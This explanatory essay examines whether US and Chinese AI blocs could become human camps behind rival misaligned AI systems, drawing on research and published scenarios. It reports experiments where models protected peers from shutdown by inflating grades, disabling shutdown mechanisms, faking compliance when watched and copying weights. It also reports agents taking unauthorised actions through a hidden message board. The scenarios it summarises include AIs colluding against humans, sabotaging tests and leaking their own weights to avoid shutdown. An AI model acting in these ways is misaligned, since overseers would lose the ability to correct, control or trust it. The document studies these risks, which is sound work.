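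Countries that relied on American troops and weapons were generally more likely to restrict Huawei, while trade with the United States made little difference. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts American forces, fits this pattern for AI chips. The pattern is weaker for AI models. Japan also hosts American forces and kept Huawei out of its networks, but it is not expected to reject Chinese models for low-risk work.

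The comparison with 5G also fails because buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives. A government that refused Huawei could avoid both American and Chinese suppliers by buying from Ericsson in Sweden or Nokia in Finland, but no European or Japanese company can fill a large order for advanced AI chips. Huawei's position has also changed. It sold 5G equipment cheaply and in large quantities, but it can't make enough AI chips for China.

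Countries have more freedom in choosing AI models than they had in choosing 5G equipment. A phone company keeps its equipment for years, while a tax office can test Llama beside Qwen and switch within weeks if its application is simple. When Washington campaigned against Chinese 5G equipment, it asked governments to pay more for a similar network, and inspectors could check the masts. In a campaign against Chinese models, it would be asking governments to delete free software from their own servers, and it would have to rely on their word that they had done so.

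## Whether national blocs could become human camps behind rival AI systems

If AI systems became misaligned, pursuing aims that their developers and users did not intend, countries that depend on American AI could end up supporting different systems from countries that depend on Chinese AI. An AI faction is a misaligned AI system, or a group of them, together with the people and states that support it. No such faction exists today. The worry is that people divided into factions would get worse terms from the AI systems than people who could refuse them together.

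The argument has five steps, and separate blocs make some of them much likelier than others:

| Step | Do separate blocs make it likelier? |
|---|---|
| States come to depend on one side's AI | Yes, by definition |
| The systems on both sides gain real power and are misaligned | Somewhat, because rivalry discourages caution |
| The two sides' systems pursue different aims | Somewhat, because the two sides train their models separately |
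| People cannot or will not leave their side's system | Yes, strongly |
| Humanity therefore cannot bargain with the systems as one | Yes, as long as the systems still need something from people |

If each of the first four steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent.

### Dependence and power

Most countries today depend on American chips but can run both American and Chinese models. The argument that national blocs could become human camps behind rival AI systems holds only if countries also come to depend on one side's AI systems. That would be more likely if the best models were closed and far ahead of the freely available ones.

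AI systems could gain power gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, governments have less reason to listen to citizens, and citizens have less power to make them listen. A finance ministry that lets an AI system draft its budget can overrule the draft at first, but after ten years it may have no staff who could write one.

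Competition between states speeds up the shift of decisions from people to AI, because a government that waits for people to decide may fall behind one that doesn't. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the committee that oversees the leading American AI company hears evidence that the company's best model is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

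Misalignment arises in training rather than from rivalry, and it could affect a single worldwide project too. But rivalry can reduce the time and computing power that developers spend on preventing it. The effect of having more leading developers is less certain, according to AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*. Having more systems makes it more likely both that at least one is trustworthy and that at least one is not.

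### Whether the two sides' systems would pursue different aims

Nobody chooses a misaligned system's aims, so two companies that train models separately would probably not produce models with the same unintended aims. But American and Chinese models are not fully separate. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models, and if distillation passed on hidden traits as well as skills, an unintended aim could spread from one side's models to the other's.

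In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), mainly with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3-4B. For each animal, the teacher wrote 10,000 usable number sequences. They trained the student on these sequences with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the model's own weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. A table of weights W₀ becomes W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two narrow tables of new numbers, α sets the strength of the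 correction, and the rank r is the width of the narrow tables. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction. The researchers then asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each.

Before training, 8.9 per cent of the student model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 50.4 per cent at LoRA rank 32 but only about 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

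The effect also depended on the opening instruction that identifies the model. The researchers trained the student with Qwen's standard instruction, and when they left it out of the test, the figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. They found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1.

Given these results, distillation would be unlikely to carry a hidden aim from Claude to a Chinese model. A company building a flagship model would probably train all its weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same or a very similar base model. However, Nief and colleagues tested harmless preferences in models far smaller than today's best. They also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it works.

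A model built on Qwen's weights would start with any hidden aim that Qwen had, whichever country adapted it. The two sides' systems are therefore more likely to differ if each side trains its own models from scratch, which full separation would encourage.

### Experiments on whether models protect each other

AI systems with different aims could still cooperate against people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI agent from shutdown. They used five American models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese ones: GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

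Each model got an ordinary office task. One task was to grade another agent's work, and a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. Another was to move recent files off a server that was about to be shut down. The server also held the other agent's weights, which were too old to count as recent. The model also learned from company files or a stored memory how well it had worked with the other agent, summed up in a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in April 2026 that "the peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all."

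All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism, behaving properly only when they seemed to be under observation, or copying its weights to another server. They protected cooperative agents more often, in up to 99 per cent of runs, but also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and trust score. In most cases the effect was in the same direction as before, but its size was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model.

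The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI agent. Fortune reported that the original researchers had suggested two explanations for the protection, a general reluctance to harm others or "something resembling AI solidarity". The human comparison matters for the idea of AI factions because it favours the first explanation.

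Safety training may change the form of this behaviour more than its frequency. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of training after it had learned to follow instructions. The combined rate of misconduct barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent.

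Potter and colleagues found that models made stronger efforts to preserve themselves when another agent was present.

The experiments used invented office scenes, and another model, GPT-4.1 mini, did part of the scoring. In a case outside the laboratory, AI agents inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, the library of open models, in 2026. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that they had set up a message board to communicate and took unauthorised actions to help one another. All of them worked for the same company, so the case is weak evidence about whether American and Chinese systems would cooperate. The experiments show that a model may deceive its operator to help another system, but not that models favour AI over people or their own country's AI over a rival's.

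### Why people might stay with their side's system

A country that discovered its main AI system was misaligned would presumably want to replace it. If blocs were exclusive, the only system of similar ability might belong to a hostile power, and the country's military would be reluctant to rely on that power's software. The country might also have to replace its chips and cloud services along with the model.

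People might also not believe the warning. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell China that its best model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run tests designed by an American AI on their own machines, and the tests find nothing wrong. The Americans suspect that the Chinese model sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in the data centres, but neither side can settle whether it did.

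Governments already have some difficulty deciding whether to trust CAISI's reports on Chinese models, and may want to check the findings themselves. The problem would be worse if each bloc had its own testers and distrusted the other's, because it could then take months for anyone to believe a true warning from abroad.

Officials might also grow attached to a system that gives them excellent advice every day. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, senior officials feel that losing the AI would be like losing both a laptop and a best friend. Officials could form this attachment without national blocs, but rivalry between blocs would give them a patriotic justification for it.

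### A bargaining example with invented numbers

How much people lose by being divided depends on their alternatives. Suppose there are two blocs, each dependent on its own AI system, and each system offers its people just enough to keep them. On a scale of how well people live, the rival system would offer them 10, but the difficulty of switching would lower that by 7. They would end up with 3, so their own system needs to offer only 3.

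Now suppose that all countries could act together to refuse both systems, and would have 6 without them. Just by threatening to refuse, they could force each system to offer 6, twice as much as before. A bloc that refused on its own would be left with 0, because the other bloc would still have its AI and could outcompete or defeat the bloc that refused.

If people lose only 2 by switching, the rival's offer is worth 8 to them. They then do better by playing the two systems off against each other than by threatening to refuse both. The two strategies are worth the same when people lose 4 by switching, since 10 − 4 = 6.

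| Situation | What rivalry secures for a bloc | What joint refusal secures |
|---|---|---|
| The systems compete, and switching costs 7 | 3 | 6 |
| The systems compete, and switching costs 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The systems collude | 0 | 6 |

The most worrying case is the bottom row of the table, where the AI systems agree not to take each other's people. Competition between the systems then stops protecting people. A bloc has no rival offer to accept, so low switching costs don't help, and its only alternative is to refuse alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong, along with miscoordination and conflict.

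Joint refusal would be hard to organise. Suppose each bloc would get 6 if both gave up their AI systems, but a bloc that secretly kept its system could dominate the world and get 8, leaving the other with 0. Each bloc would then prefer to cheat, so a promise would not be enough and each side would need to inspect the other's data centres. If cheating brought only 5, both would gain by keeping the agreement as long as each trusted the other to do so.

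All of this assumes that the systems need something from people, such as labour, electricity or permission to build, and that they keep their promises. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken the first assumption. Once machines run the power stations and factories, people's refusal to cooperate might barely affect an AI system, and even a united humanity would have little to bargain with. Unity is therefore most useful before governments have handed over control of their economies and armies.

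### How published scenarios treat the problem

Both endings of *AI 2027* involve a deal between the American and Chinese systems at the expense of at least some people. In the darker ending, the American system, Agent-5, advises most senior American officials by early 2028. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems have somewhat different aims, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both countries deploy their AI more widely.

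In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese AI systems propose a peace treaty in 2029. Under the treaty, both countries replace their AI with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems design together. Consensus-1 serves the aims of those systems, though people expect it to serve both nations. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the more hopeful ending, American developers build a trustworthy system called Safer-4. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which it would abandon China in return for some of the resources in space. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole discussion, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy treaty. The Chinese government falls around 2030 after its own AI sabotages its response to protests. Americans benefit from this deal, so an agreement between AI systems need not harm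 everyone equally.

The 2026 scenario from AI Futures comes closer to describing AI factions. In it, the United States orders the shutdown of a misaligned system called Agent-4. Agent-4 leaks its own weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance, and that any government that runs it can switch it off at will.

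In the scenario, the United States threatens to punish any country that hosts Agent-4 and offers 15 per cent of its AI computing power to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Japan, Germany, France and other close allies side with the United States. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and begin to use Agent-4, at first for minor tasks. These camps don't follow today's groupings, since India and Brazil are on the same side even though India has signed the Pax Silica Declaration and Brazil has signed the WAICO agreement.

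The host governments don't share Agent-4's aims or fully trust it. They want a counterweight to the United States, and renting American computing power would leave them dependent. Countries that hedge between the United States and China today have similar motives, which makes the decision to host Agent-4 the most believable part of the story. Over time, some hosts let Agent-4 control drones and missiles.

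The camps don't get what they hoped for. The Chinese system takes half of space, Agent-4 takes a quarter, and the American system keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies. Agent-4's hosts hear only about an arms-control treaty. The people in a camp have helped their system bargain, but it has no reason to share what it gained with them.

Kokotajlo says the events feel a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic to him, though similar things often happen in the group's simulation exercises. He also admits a flaw in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where the misaligned American system does not resist being shut down. The similar endings are weak evidence that such a deal is likely, because the same group produced both scenarios and the later one borrowed Consensus-1 from the earlier.

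The group has also revised its dates. The 2026 scenario explains that when *AI 2027* came out, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, though it was not the middle of their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, moved closer to the original date. The group now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

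*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a preferred outcome. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. In the bargaining example, this plan secures the option of joint refusal before any AI system is strong enough to make that option worthless.

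### Three objections

Today's camps form around governments rather than AI systems, and no state supports a model for the model's own sake. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, describes a contest between the United States and its allies on one side and the Chinese Communist Party on the other, with AI as a means of repression and of changing the balance of power. Anthropic sells American AI and has an interest in that contest, but its account describes 2026 better than an account of rival AI factions would.

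However, a faction could form without anyone changing sides. If a government came to rely on one system for its intelligence reports, weapons and economic plans, citizens loyal to the government would in effect be supporting the system too. From outside, the faction might look like an ordinary alliance. The objection therefore shows that the process has not seriously begun, but not that national loyalty would prevent it. National loyalty could even help a misaligned system, because people would treat attacks on the system as attacks on their country.

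A second difficulty for the argument is that the same models run on both sides. American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and so do several countries that depend on American chips. As long as this continues, leaving one side's models is easy, and the world stays near the row of the table with a switching cost of 2. This is the best reason to think that AI factions are unlikely in the near future. But it could change, because either government could restrict access to its country's best models, and the most capable ones are already closed.

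Shared models also carry a risk. If Qwen had a hidden aim, it would be present in both hospitals in Singapore and offices in California. Humanity would have the same problem everywhere at once instead of dividing into two camps.

Dividing the world between two AI systems may be safer than sharing one, because it could keep one failure from reaching everyone. Suppose any AI system has a 10 per cent chance of failing disastrously. If the whole world uses one system, that is also the chance of a disaster reaching everyone. If two blocs use separate systems that fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails is 19 per cent.

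Whether the split reduces the risk of a worldwide disaster depends on how far a failure spreads. If each bloc's system has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a failure ruins only that bloc's power grid, the split cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 1. But if a failure releases a biological weapon, borders offer little protection, and the split raises the risk to 19 per cent. These figures assume that the failures are independent, which they may not be, since developers on both sides use similar methods and much of the same internet text. The benefit comes from using different systems, which doesn't require exclusive blocs. Singapore, for example, can switch between the versions of its national model without changing allies.

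### What the United States and China have agreed

To refuse dangerous systems together, the United States and China would have to agree on what to refuse and be able to check each other's compliance. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology super intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides were due to meet for the dialogue by November.

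*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

If an American system copied itself to servers in Chongqing, American officials could use the incident channel to quickly tell their Chinese counterparts what to look for. However, the published wording doesn't oblige either government to report an incident, and it doesn't help the government receiving a warning judge whether it is honest. Regular contact between the same officials might help more with that judgment than the channel would.

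The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

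An agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI could limit how much power AI systems gain, because a system that can't fire weapons has less to threaten people with. But keeping humans "involved" could mean anything from a general planning an attack to a soldier approving an AI's targets every few seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

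The American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies came into force on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts told CNA that the new chip limits would be one test of the two countries' improved relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The limits may slow the development of a dangerous Chinese system, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

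Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about losing control of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

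The essay also supports Beijing's case for international rules that China would help write, and it commits the government to nothing. But it makes loss of control a subject that Chinese officials can raise openly. If American diplomats ever had to warn Beijing about a Chinese system, they would be raising a danger that the party's own journal had already described.
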